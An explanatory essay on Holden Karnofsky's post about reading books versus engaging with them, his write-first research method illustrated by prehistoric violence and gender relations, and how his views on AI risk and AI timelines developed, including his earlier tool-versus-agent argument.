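# Holden Karnofsky's "Reading books vs. engaging with them"

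## What the post claims about reading a book

*Reading books vs. engaging with them* is a short post about how much a person learns from a serious nonfiction book and how many hours that takes. Holden Karnofsky published it on the blog Cold Takes on 20 October 2021. He argues that people learn very little from reading through such a book once. He thinks they learn far more if they spend the same hours on the arguments about the book or on writing out their judgement of it.

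In 2007, Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which makes grants. When the post appeared, he was running it with Alexander Berger, whose promotion he had announced earlier that year in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, and Harvard's page *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as a member of technical staff at the AI company Anthropic.

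Cold Takes was Karnofsky's personal blog. In *First Post* (2021), he explained that he chose the name because he wrote most entries at least a month before posting them. One theme he planned was "applied epistemology", meaning how to decide what to believe about an important question when there is no time to take in even 1% of the relevant knowledge. A post on whether to read long books fits that theme. According to *About (+highlights)*, he no longer prioritizes the blog, though he still thinks many of the old posts are worth reading.

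### The two tables

Karnofsky imagines someone deciding whether to read a 500-page book. He gives one table of what he thinks most people expect to get out of it and another of his own estimates. Both tables use a single percentage for how much the reader will "understand and retain". The table below puts his figures side by side. Its last column shows how many percentage points each option adds per hour, compared with the 10% he gives for the title alone.

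| What the reader does | Hours | What most people expect | Karnofsky's estimate | Points per hour beyond the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the title | seconds | 1% | 10% | – |
| Skims the book | 3 | 33% | 12% | 0.7 |
| Reads it quickly | 8 | 67% | 13% | 0.4 |
| Reads it slowly | 16 | 90% | 15% | 0.3 |
| Reads reviews and discussions instead | 2 | – | 25% | 7.5 |
| Reads it slowly three times, three years apart | 48 | – | 33% | 0.5 |
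| Studies one dispute about the book and writes a verdict | 16 | – | 33% | 1.4 |
| Writes a summary and verdict on every key point | 50–100 | – | 50% | 0.4–0.8 |

Karnofsky's reading times are plausible, but his percentages are contentious. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults read English nonfiction silently at 238 words a minute on average. If a page holds 350 words, a 500-page book takes a little over 12 hours, which is between Karnofsky's times for a quick reading and a slow one.

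Karnofsky contrasts simple reading with active engagement. Simple reading means going through a text once without writing about it, checking it or consulting its critics. Active engagement means checking the text's sources, weighing critics against the author, or writing one's own summary and verdict. Reading only a few reviews is neither, but it has by far the best rate in the table.

### The reasons behind the estimates

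Karnofsky's figure for reading a title is 10%, while the figure he attributes to most people is 1%. He reasons that authors work very hard to pack as much of their message as they can into the title and the one-line pitch, so anyone who wants only the general gist already has it. Part of the difference also arises because his option includes the sentence or two that people usually say when they introduce the book, and the 1% option doesn't.

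Karnofsky bases his claims about skimming and simple reading on his sense of how much he retains and on impressions of other people that he admits are "perhaps unfair". When one person has read a book and another has only heard people talk about it, he often can't tell from their knowledge which is which. This is thin evidence, because casual talk about a book rarely goes past the gist and so wouldn't show most of what a careful reader had gained. Still, many readers will recognise the experience, whether they had read the book or only heard about it.

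Karnofsky gives reviews 25% because good reviewers know the field better than a lay reader and have probably read the book more carefully. If they have picked out the parts that matter most, good and bad, a person who remembers only those parts has done better than most slow readers. He would like the two hours to include the author's replies, so that the reader hears both sides.

Karnofsky points out that the row for three readings looks odd, because the reader learns more from the later readings than from the first. The first reading adds 5 percentage points to what the reader gets from the title alone, and the next two add 18 between them. He thinks this is right, because it is hard to notice the important passages before knowing the whole argument and having had it in mind for a while. He adds that hearing other people discuss the book between readings also helps. This makes the comparison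 slightly less clear, because the 33% includes what the reader learned from six years of occasional conversations, but the 48 hours don't include the time those conversations took.

To study a dispute about a book, Karnofsky starts with the reviews, then finds the passages they refer to and reads those closely. He checks the footnotes independently and looks elsewhere in the book for terms he doesn't know. Then he writes down who he thinks is being fairer, with the exact quotations that best support that judgement. He never reads the whole book. This takes 16 hours, the same as one slow reading, but he values it at "something like 5x as much". He scores it at 33%, which is 23 points above reading only the title, while a slow reading is 5 points above. He gives no separate reason for the 33%.

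The last row describes the most laborious approach. For each key point in the book, Karnofsky writes a summary, the best counterargument, and his own conclusion with his reasons, which often means reading the central passages five to ten times. He says he knows hugely more about the books he has treated this way. He still puts the figure for this row at only 50%, because he doubts that anyone can understand more than half of a serious book without spending a lot of independent time in its field.

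### What the numbers imply

By the post's estimates, a reader with sixteen hours could read one book slowly and understand and retain 15% of it, or work through one dispute about a book and retain 33%. The same sixteen hours would cover reviews of eight different books, at 25% each. With a hundred hours, the choice is between fifty books at 25%, through reviews, and a single book at 50%.

Karnofsky's figures also imply a low return on going beyond reviews. If the sixteen hours a dispute takes include the two spent on reviews, going from the reviews to the dispute adds 8 points for 14 more hours, or about 0.6 an hour. Going on to the full written assessment adds 17 points for another 34 to 84 hours, or between 0.2 and 0.5 an hour. A reader who wanted only to collect as many points as possible would read reviews and never go further. Karnofsky doesn't draw that conclusion. He says that the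 value of one simple reading is "awkwardly small" and that the value of large investments is awkwardly large by comparison, which his figures also support.

The case for reading reviews is much more robust than the case for studying a dispute. If one slow reading gives 90%, as most people think, it yields 5 points an hour beyond the title, still less than the 7.5 for reviews, which take only two hours. Studying a dispute takes exactly as long as a slow reading, so it loses its advantage if a slow reading gives more than 33%. A reader who remembers books better than Karnofsky does could therefore accept his claim about reviews but reject his claim about active engagement.

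One reason to spend the extra time reading in depth is that points of understanding are not interchangeable. A person with the gist of eight books may be unable to say whether any of them is right, and someone who has to act on a book's central claim needs to know that.

Another reason is that reviews are only as good as the reviewers, and two hours of reading reviews gives a layperson little means of judging who is reliable. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, a post from the following month, Karnofsky describes suspending his trust in other people's judgement and tracing a claim back to the original evidence as far as he can. He can't do this often, and he says that 99% of what he believes still depends on some form of trust. So he goes deep into a small part of a subject, looks for the people who reason well about that part, and then trusts them on the rest. On this view, the benefit of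 14 extra hours on a dispute goes well beyond 8 points about one book, because the reader also learns which critics to believe about the next one, which Karnofsky's table doesn't count.

The easiest inquiry of this kind is to check whether a critic has described an author fairly, which doesn't require deciding who is right. Karnofsky writes that he has been surprised by how many misdescriptions he finds, and that by default he no longer trusts any claim that a person said something, even when it comes with a quotation.

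Karnofsky's own practice is looser than that rule. In January 2022, readers were urging him to review *The Dawn of Everything*, a history of humanity by David Graeber and David Wengrow that runs to more than 500 pages. In *Book non-review*, he explains why he declined. He had read the first chapter and three reviews, looking for claims that seemed likely to be well supported and would change his mind about something important if true. He found none. The closest was the claim that colonial settlers captured or adopted by Indigenous societies almost always chose to stay. Daniel Immerwahr, reviewing the book in *The Nation*, objected that the only scholarly authority Graeber and Wengrow cite for this, a 1977 dissertation, argues the opposite. Karnofsky quotes the objection at length but doesn't mention checking the dissertation. That seems good enough for deciding whether to read the book, but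 it would not be enough to conclude that Graeber and Wengrow had misused their source, at least by the standard he had published two months before.

The reader still has to choose which dispute to study. Karnofsky addressed that choice in *Learning By Writing* (February 2022), where he recommends writing down a provisional answer first and then reading to test it.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

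All of these figures are Karnofsky's introspective estimates. He did not test himself or anyone else, and he calls the numbers "pretty weird-seeming". He cites none of the experiments psychologists have run on how rereading and writing affect learning.

One problem with the scale is that "understand and retain" combines two different things. A reader can follow an argument perfectly and forget it within months, or remember a thesis for decades without grasping why a specialist would doubt it. Karnofsky's reasons shift between the two. He rates simple reading low mainly because he forgets what he reads, but his ceiling of 50% is about understanding, since he thinks a reader lacks years in the field, which a better memory wouldn't supply. He also doesn't say what the percentage measures. It can't be the share of the book's facts, because then reviews would never beat a slow reading. It must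 give more weight to the important parts, which someone has to choose, and in the row for reviews the reviewers choose them.

The table is probably best read as a ranking with rough guesses at the size of the gaps, and even the ranking is a bold claim.

After a reader objected, Karnofsky narrowed the post's scope by adding a note that it concerns people who read books for a general audience to inform themselves casually in areas where they are not experts. He agreed that for someone with a lot of existing expertise, skimming or simply reading is often best, though such a person is probably reading reports, academic papers and colleagues' notes more than books. This exception fits his account of rereading, because an expert brings to the first reading much of the context that a layperson has only by the second or third, and can see at once which passages are new. His criticism concerns only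 the value of reading for learning, and in *Learning By Writing* he recommends reading as a superior leisure activity.

### What people say they have read

Anyone who follows the table gets what Karnofsky calls a "raw deal" on sounding educated. A person who has studied the reviews can't claim to have read the book, while someone who read it and retained less can. He says the two will have spent the same amount of time, which fits the sixteen hours he allows for a dispute but not the two he allows for reviews. A person who has spent a hundred hours on a book can say only "I read it" in casual conversation, and so can someone who paged through it on holiday. He expects people who adopt his view to read far fewer books and to feel embarrassed about how few.

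Karnofsky had already proposed a remedy in *Honesty about reading*, posted on 14 July 2021, the day after Cold Takes opened. He complains there of a vague social pressure to have read a great many things. People hardly ever say that they enjoyed skimming something or that their opinion comes from a few sections of it, and he would like both to be normal. He thinks readers should find the parts of a piece that bear on their question, read those carefully, and take much of the rest from critical reviews. They should then say openly which sections and reviews they used, so that listeners know how much weight to give their opinion.

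Karnofsky thinks critics should by default present their objections as things the piece seems to get wrong, and admit that they may have missed something. He thinks this applies even to critics who have read every word, since they can easily miss key parts too.

Karnofsky also thinks authors should give anything longer than a couple of thousand words an easy-to-find summary that presents the main evidence, explains why the piece matters, answers the chief objections and shows where each point is treated more fully. When someone tells him that he must read a piece because it proves something, and he can't see where it does so without reading 10,000 words, he closes the tab and forgets the argument. He thinks this is the right response. It does favour arguments that are easy to summarise, and a case built gradually from many small pieces of evidence will fare badly with a reader like him even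 when it is sound.

A reader can agree with Karnofsky and still feel the pressure he describes. In *Reconsidering Reading* (2022), the Passing Time blogger says he was tracking a goal of three books a month in a spreadsheet with graphs when he came across the two posts. He had been telling friends that Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* had changed his whole understanding of evolution. When he asked himself how much of the book he had retained, he guessed about 10–15%. He decided that he would learn a subject better from summaries, reviews and his own writing, but he kept his target of three books a month.

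## Reading to answer a question: has life got better over history?

In *Learning By Writing*, Karnofsky describes how he reads when he wants to form an opinion. He writes down what he calls a working hypothesis long before he is qualified to have one, then reads whatever seems most likely to change it. His main example is the claim that life has got gradually and consistently better over human history.

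The procedure has eight steps. Karnofsky picks a topic, reads a little about it, and writes down and defends an "incredibly premature hypothesis". He then lists the weaknesses in his case, chooses one sub-question to read about, and revises the claim or switches sides. He repeats this cycle of writing, criticising, reading and revising many times. Finally, he shows a draft to other people and repeats the cycle in response to the problems they find.

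### Two bold answers, both wrong

Karnofsky looks for topics that are important if true, meaning the claim would matter if correct and he can't name a concrete reason why it is wrong. For the first round of reading, he wants only the one to three most prominent pieces on each side. For this question, he chose two books by the psychologist Steven Pinker, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*. He read the parts about whether life has improved and skipped the parts about why. Then he looked for critics who responded directly to the parts he had read, and most of what he found was about how peaceful hunter-gatherers had been.

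Karnofsky's first hypothesis was that life had improved throughout history. He wrote that good records covered only the last few hundred years, but that nobody had evidence of a happier distant past. He thought it fair to assume that early times fitted the same trend, since hunter-gatherers had been very violent.

He then listed the weak points. All his charts came from books that might be biased, so he should look for charts that Pinker had left out. He had only skimmed the critics. And even if hunter-gatherers were violent, other parts of their lives might have been good, as Wikipedia suggested.

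Next he reversed the claim, as he often does before the evidence has convinced him. He now proposed that hunter-gatherers had got some very important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, that agriculture had destroyed this, and that people had been recovering ever since. He looked for the best case for this view, concentrating on violence and gender relations, where he changed his main claim several times. He now thinks both bold versions are wrong.

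### What he concluded

Pinker's critics object that his high death rates for early societies come mostly from settled peoples, while the earliest humans were probably nomadic. In the Cold Takes post *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans*, Karnofsky tried to separate the two groups. Among 30 societies with published rates, he could identify only three as nomadic foragers.

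| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| All 30 societies (median) | 420 |
| Murngin | 330 |
| Tiwi | 160 |
| !Kung | 42 |
| World today, including suicides, poisonings, executions and road injuries | 35.4 |
| World today, homicide, war and terrorism only | 7.4 |

He concluded with low confidence that violence rose when people settled down, around 10,000 BCE or earlier, and with moderate confidence that it is lower today than in prehistory. He found almost no evidence of what happened between the first settlements and about 1300 CE, when estimates from court records begin in parts of Europe. He also doubts Pinker's claim that the first states made people safer, because nearly all the states in Pinker's comparison date from 1600 or later.

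Three societies are a very small sample, and the classification of one of them may be unreliable. Karnofsky counts the Murngin as nomadic because a 2009 paper by Bowles does, but he had found what seemed to be four errors in the eight rows of that paper's table. He says he wouldn't be shocked if today's world turned out to be as violent as nomadic societies once large wars and atrocities are included. Professor Roscoe called the data on war deaths "exceptionally fragile" in his comments on What We Owe the Future's *How violent was the pre-agricultural world* (2023), a later report on which Karnofsky also commented.

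Karnofsky's *Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad* relies mainly on a 1986 paper by Hayden and colleagues, who scored 33 foraging societies on 13 properties. Women had little or no voice in the band's affairs in 19 of the societies, and apparently could not become leaders in 25. Only six societies had neither restriction, and Karnofsky considers two of those, the Agta and the Mara, good candidates for equality.

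This surprised him, because Wikipedia and Google had led him to think that scholars agreed that hunter-gatherer men and women were equal. When he followed Wikipedia's citations, he found that one source for a sentence about African hunter-gatherers was a paper on 9,000-year-old burials in the Americas. Another was a chapter that quotes the anthropologist Turnbull as saying that a Mbuti woman is in no way a man's social inferior, but also that the Mbuti consider a certain amount of wife-beating good.

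Karnofsky's best guess is that life got worse around the time agriculture began and has improved in recent centuries, but the long period in between is mostly a mystery. In the Cold Takes post *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times*, he estimates that more than 35% of hunter-gatherer children died before the age of ten, against less than 1% of children in rich countries now, but he marks mental health and self-assessed well-being as unknown.

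### Why the writing comes first

Karnofsky thinks many people try the more natural order of studying both sides of every point and then writing, and that this fails because a broad question splits into so many smaller ones. Whether life has got better depends on the measure of life and the period. Ten measures and five periods make fifty questions, and each may have its own scholarly dispute.

Writing the claim down shows which of these questions matter. Once Karnofsky had written that a huge number of charts show improvement over the last few centuries, he could see that studying any one chart closely would hardly affect his answer. His answer was much more likely to change if he learned about the period before the charts begin, or found that someone had cherry-picked them, so he focused his reading on those two questions. At this stage he skips around in books for the passages most likely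 to change his mind, and often reads those several times.

This also shows how to choose a dispute to study, which the table in *Reading books vs. engaging with them* doesn't explain. A dispute is worth studying if settling it could overturn something the reader has already written. Karnofsky thinks always having a hypothesis is probably the biggest difference between reading a lot while retaining little and forming views whose reasons he can remember. That is an impression, like his percentages, but the argument about choosing what to read doesn't depend on it.

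### How the work ends

An early hypothesis narrows the reading but doesn't guarantee that it will end. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky reconstructs an example from memory. In 2007, after GiveWell had emailed 107 charities and heard back from 59, he tried to explain what its recommendations meant. He first wrote that GiveWell had looked for the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, but realised he couldn't claim to have found it. He then wrote that the choice was more or less arbitrary, which he could defend but which gave nobody a reason to read on.

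In his third attempt, he claimed that the top charities were those with verifiable, demonstrated impact. This seemed worth arguing, but he felt he should first check the websites of the 48 charities that had not taken part. He expected this to take eight hours, but after two weeks of reading bad papers about wells, iron supplements and health workers, he was only a third of the way through the list. Looking back, he thinks he could have avoided the work by rephrasing a sentence.

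Most of the remedies in Karnofsky's *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* are ways of doing less work, and the most important is to restate the claim. For example, he called the years 0 to 1000 a mystery and argued only that nobody should be confident about them, rather than trying to establish how life changed in each part of the world.

He also outlines, as early as possible, what he expects to show and what kind of evidence will show it. When one part fails, he revises the outline before doing more research. If a question would take too long to answer, he writes down his best guess and adds the question to a list for later. GiveWell's reports used to end with such a list, and he would ask colleagues whether they wanted to spend another 100 hours on a point or write a few sentences and move on.

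To decide when a piece is good enough, Karnofsky asks how many hours a critic would need to show that its conclusion is very wrong, or much less robust than the writer claims. He considers three critics: anyone in the world, a well-informed person who isn't too hard to reach, and a reasonably smart person who knows little about the subject. He recalls that GiveWell became much more successful with donors when the third kind of critic would have needed at least ten hours.

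This is a sensible standard for questions that belong to no established field, but it measures how hard a claim is to refute, not how likely it is to be true. Scarce evidence makes almost any claim about prehistory hard to refute. A writer can also make a claim harder to refute by weakening it, for example by saying only that the first millennium is a mystery. Karnofsky guards against this by requiring that the claim still be worth making, but he has to judge that for himself. He also warns that his shortcuts suit people who are already determined to examine the strongest parts of both sides. He thinks most people who write about important questions instead publish a belief with some evidence they haven't looked at carefully.

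### The book he didn't read

A month before he published the eight steps, Karnofsky decided against reading *The Dawn of Everything*. Besides the first chapter and the three reviews, he had read a Twitter thread by the economist Brad DeLong. The only important factual claim he noticed was the one about colonial captives, which Immerwahr had called false.

Immerwahr's account of the dissertation behind that claim is accurate. In *The Assimilation of Captives on the American Frontier*, Heard (1977) studied more than 100 people whom Indigenous groups captured between 1528 and 1885. He concluded that age at capture mattered most. Children taken before puberty almost always adopted their captors' way of life, while older captives usually still wanted to go home. Indigenous children raised in white families assimilated in much the same way. Heard was testing a speculation that children who knew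 both ways of life invariably preferred the Indigenous one, which is very close to the claim Graeber and Wengrow cite him for.

Heard's dissertation does give Graeber and Wengrow some support. He writes that a considerable number of captives resisted rescue, and that some tried to rejoin their captors after being forced to return. In the notes to *The Dawn of Everything*, Graeber and Wengrow cite "the evidence compiled" in the dissertation, along with writers of the period such as Benjamin Franklin. One could argue from these cases that Indigenous life attracted many settlers. But Graeber and Wengrow claim that settlers captured by Indigenous people almost invariably stayed, while Indigenous people captured by settlers almost invariably left. Heard drew the opposite conclusion from his cases, and their notes don't mention it. A critic with no special knowledge could find his conclusion in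 a few minutes by reading the abstract.

The problem extends beyond one footnote. Quillette's hostile review, *'The Dawn of Everything' and the Politics of Human Prehistory* (2022), compares the book with the work of the writers it attacks. Graeber and Wengrow attribute to Jared Diamond the view that farming ended equality "everywhere and forever", but Diamond had written that the developments from bands to states "were neither ubiquitous, nor irreversible, nor linear". DeLong (2025) still finds the book's factual basis too thin for so grand a narrative.

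Reviewers also found more to like than Karnofsky's post conveys. Immerwahr's review in The Nation, *David Graeber and David Wengrow's Anarchist History of Humanity*, calls the book's central idea, that early people designed their societies deliberately, "electrifying". Karnofsky does not quote this praise. Scheidel (2022), in *Resetting History's Dial?*, accuses Graeber and Wengrow of misleading readers through rhetoric, but credits them with considerable strengths, including their doubts about the link between state power and civilisation.

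### Whether the authors' replies change the picture

Karnofsky advises reading the author's answers to reviews too, but he mentions none here. Graeber had died in 2020, but Wengrow, according to Chicago Review, engages with nearly all the book's critics online. Wengrow also wrote a long letter about the review by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, one of the three Karnofsky had read, and The New York Review of Books printed it with Appiah's response. The letter may have appeared too late for Karnofsky's post, but it is still a fair way to test whether the reviews had misled him.

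Appiah concedes a small point to Wengrow. He had said that the authors see a "gynocentric" society at Çatalhöyük, a Neolithic site in Turkey, and he accepts that they never use that word there. But he points out that they do write of matriarchy, in a special sense that they define.

The argument about huge prehistoric settlements in Ukraine matters more, because Graeber and Wengrow present them as cities without rulers. Wengrow accuses Appiah of misrepresenting the archaeologist John Chapman. He says Chapman allows for several models, from seasonal to fairly permanent occupation, and considers the sites cities under all of them. Appiah replies by citing a 2017 article in which Chapman says "the only logical response" is to adopt a model with seasonal visitors or far fewer residents. Appiah adds that some archaeologists call even a small settlement a city if it is the largest in its area,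 and that cities in this sense can't help show whether dense crowds can live without rulers.

Appiah also has the stronger argument about Teotihuacan, in Mexico. Graeber and Wengrow write of a "general consensus" that the city rejected overlords. Wengrow responds that recent studies support this, and that a book listing every dissenting view would be two or three times as long. Appiah replies that the dissenters include scholars the book cites in support, one of whom compares the city to Renaissance Venice, a republic under a doge. He argues only that readers should know the egalitarian reading is disputed, not that it is wrong.

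The replies would therefore have confirmed Karnofsky's doubts about the book's support, and they fit his expectation that most claims about the distant past end in "maybe, who knows". But they weaken his other complaint, that the captives were the only sign of an important factual claim. The claim that thousands of people lived together for centuries without rulers would also be important if true, and Appiah recommends the attitude "Interesting if true". Karnofsky knew that life without states was a major theme, but said he would rather hope for modern experiments than "read archeological tea leaves". He already thought that no form of social organisation should be ruled out in advance, so even a well-attested ancient example might not have changed his view much.

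A more serious omission concerns his own research. His conclusion that violence rose when people settled down assumes that the earliest humans were mostly nomadic, which he calls a widely held view but not a consensus. Graeber and Wengrow attack the closely related belief that people before farming lived only in small egalitarian bands, and Appiah mentions their examples of foraging societies with aristocrats and slaves. If many early foragers were settled and hierarchical, there may have been no general rise in violence to explain. By the method of *Learning By Writing*, Karnofsky should have started from his written claim and read the pages on foragers. Those pages might not have settled the question, but he had less reason to skip the book entirely than to read only part of it.

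### Finding what one is looking for

Committing to an answer early risks confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept whatever supports what one already believes. Graeber showed this in 2017 when, according to Quillette, he asked on Twitter for "handy rebuttals" to figures showing that poverty, illiteracy and child labour had fallen. He defended this as a scientist's normal search for counter-evidence, but he had already said it was clear that right-wing think tanks had put the figures together. Karnofsky also looked for critics of encouraging charts, but those charts supported his own hypothesis, so the criticism he was looking for would have counted against it.

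Arguing the other side is the strongest safeguard in the procedure. Someone who has to defend the opposite view for a while has a reason to find its best evidence, while someone who only lists objections can choose weak ones. Karnofsky says he gets further this way than by trying to be even-handed from the start. He also reports that half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts or with conventional wisdom, which suggests that he doesn't just defend the unusual claims that attract him.

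Switching sides helps a reader examine only the positions they have already thought of. Karnofsky's two bold hypotheses both treated hunter-gatherers as a single group. When he went back and read Pinker's critics properly, he found that they separated nomadic societies from settled ones, so he no longer had to choose between his two hypotheses.

His checking could also be uneven. In the gender post he follows the citations for equality one by one and criticizes them, but he doesn't show that he checked the entries in the 33-society table the same way. He explains that he trusts specific claims more than sweeping ones, which is reasonable. But each entry is still somebody's summary of an anthropologist's report, and a reader who had found the result he now expected could easily miss an error in it.

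Outside criticism should catch such errors, and sometimes does. A reader corrected Karnofsky's claim in the gender post that Wikipedia didn't indicate which part of a book it was citing. But he asks for feedback only once he can no longer easily find flaws in his own argument, and he goes first to people he knows. By then he has made most of the choices about what to read.

The conclusion that the distant past is mostly a mystery can also affect what people read, because it gives them a reason to skip every book that offers a definite story. Karnofsky gave this view as one of his reasons for skipping *The Dawn of Everything*, though he ended the post by asking readers to point him to specific parts worth engaging with and explain why.

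## Reading and research on AI risk and AI timelines

*Reading books vs. engaging with them* doesn't mention AI, and Karnofsky had first encountered the arguments about AI risk fourteen years before he wrote it. Its connection to AI comes from his later posts on method. In *Learning By Writing*, he uses the "most important century" hypothesis, that AI could make this century the most consequential in human history, as a more complicated example of the process he had applied to hunter-gatherers. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, he lists the hypothesis among the subjects of his minimal-trust investigations.

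In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky says that Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about money and talent based on this hypothesis.

### The standard set by bed nets

In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky describes in detail one inquiry into whether insecticide-treated bed nets prevent malaria. The usual case for nets is that when researchers gave them to randomly chosen groups, fewer people in those groups fell ill or died, and that a net costs a few dollars. A Cochrane review, the most respected kind of summary of medical trials, estimates that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected.

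Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the trials behind it, some of them old and hard to find. He learned that the researchers had worked hard to get people to use the nets, sometimes visiting every day or every week, which charities don't do. He also learned that the latest trial had ended in 2001 and that none had tested the long-lasting nets charities now hand out. Since then, mosquitoes might have become resistant to the insecticide, or malaria might have become rarer for other reasons.

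GiveWell had to find out whether bed nets still worked in ordinary use. It collected data on usage and insecticide resistance, visited distributions and asked charities for their records. Some people told GiveWell that malaria fell wherever nets arrived, but in at least one case the figures behind this claim were estimates calculated on the assumption that nets work. Karnofsky came to think that people used their nets about 60–80% of the time, much as in the trials, and that the case for nets held up pretty well. He counts this among the investigations that taught him least, because it mostly confirmed the conventional view.

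No randomised trial can test whether AI will transform the world, so tracing the arguments back as far as possible leads mostly to models and judgement calls. Some of the technical evidence can be checked, but Karnofsky had not done a minimal-trust investigation of it. In the same post, he lists AI among the fields where he would still like to try one, by building a model himself, replicating a key experimental finding and seeing what happens when he changes something. Two months before the post, he had published his forecast of when AI would transform the world.

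### The tool argument

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that everything he knew about AI risk came from two blogs and a conversation with Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, later renamed MIRI, worked on the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky found the subject fascinating but felt unqualified to judge it. He was struck most by how few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views.

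In 2011 Karnofsky began to discuss the arguments more seriously with the Singularity Institute's supporters and with friends in technical jobs. He set out the resulting objections at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), posted on the forum LessWrong. The most important objection concerned the difference between a tool and an agent.

The institute expected a very powerful AI to be an agent, a system that acts in the world to maximise some quantity. Karnofsky thought it could be more like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. He described both kinds of system as first calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows the user A, its likely effects and the other good options. Programmers can separate the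 calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so he thought they could probably do so in a very intelligent system, and that the result would be extraordinarily useful and much safer.

One reply Karnofsky considered was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would be unlikely to slow down and apply the institute's safety theory, so the right response would be security measures to stop such people.

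The critique is a good example of active engagement. Karnofsky restated the institute's case in his own words as six claims and wrote out his objections. He also checked its citations. When one of the institute's papers dismissed the idea of an AI that only answers questions by citing another paper on the dangers of such an AI, he looked up the second paper. It seemed to assume that the AI would be an agent trapped in a box, which was the assumption he was questioning. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or, as with tools, incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing.

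### Why he changed his mind

Karnofsky had also drawn a conclusion about people outside the debate, and this was the part he came to think was wrong, as he explains in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). In 2012 he had assumed that such an important topic must have experts, and that they had strong arguments against the institute but weren't bothering to state them. The tool argument was his best guess at what they were thinking.

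After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them.

The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence. Karnofsky skimmed it before its release. He thought it made much the same case as the institute, but more clearly and carefully, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool argument.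 Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

The reactions to *Superintelligence* influenced Karnofsky much more than the text did. This resembles his table's advice to read reviews instead of the book, but people usually read reviews to find out what a book says and whether it is good. Karnofsky already knew the arguments from years of discussion and wanted to know whether AI researchers could answer them, which a slow reading of the book couldn't have told him. His experience also doesn't suggest that a newcomer would lose little by skimming the book, since he was closer to the well-informed readers for whom, as he later conceded, skimming is often best.

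A book's reception is weak evidence that it is right. Researchers who thought Bostrom's argument absurd had little reason to spend a week refuting it, and praise from public figures shows only that the argument appeals to them. Karnofsky partly allowed for this. He counted a conference on AI safety in early 2015 as another major reason to change his mind, but did not read the broad open letter that followed as a clear endorsement of Bostrom.

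He also learned more about the technology, which bears more directly on whether the tool argument was sound. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and he came to think that this method might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. His idea of a safe tool had depended on users being able to see how it reached its answers, which deep learning made very hard. He still thought tools had some potential.

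*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay that traces the idea of tool AI to Karnofsky's discussions in 2011, argues that tools tend to become agents. Developments since then fit that view better than his 2012 expectation that tools would be the default. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes tens of thousands of programmers discovering in December 2025 that they could leave an AI agent to do a significant project on its own. These agents do carry out actions, but the danger the institute had in mind was an agent maximising a single quantity, and an agent can finish a user's task without doing that.

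Karnofsky says it took new observations to change his mind, and he doesn't think he had missed an obvious fallacy. That seems right about his main error, which was about why experts were silent. More hours with the institute's papers would not have corrected it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, says these changes of mind turned him from a sceptic of funding work on AI risk into an advocate, which was a major reason Open Philanthropy took it on.

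### Making the case specific enough to attack

The next question was when such AI might arrive. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky recalls that he and some colleagues came to suspect that the most important century hypothesis was true, and tried to find a fatal flaw in it by talking to AI researchers, economists and others. These conversations failed because the group had picked up the ideas mostly from other people, had not confirmed many of the key facts, and couldn't state the case precisely enough to give anyone a fair chance of refuting it. Karnofsky had made the same complaint about the Singularity Institute in 2012, calling its arguments too vague to rebut.

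Open Philanthropy therefore had its staff write technical reports. Joe Carlsmith joined the team in 2019 and eventually led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) remembers an early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

Open Philanthropy then commissioned outside reviews. Machine learning researchers reviewed the report on the cost of training a human-level model, economists reviewed one on explosive growth, and specialists in probability reviewed a third. Two of the reports Karnofsky relied on had no outside review. Some reviewers disagreed with significant points, but he saw no report that contradicted a clear consensus. He believed the hypothesis more strongly after the reviews.

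This is much closer to the bed-net inquiry than his reading of *Superintelligence* was. But Karnofsky relied on his colleagues for most of the detailed work, as he recommends doing after finding people who reason well.

### The forecast of September 2021

Karnofsky forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. In the series collected on Cold Takes, his main example is AI that automates scientific and technological progress. The table compares his forecast with the three sources that also include probabilities.

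| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's forecast | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

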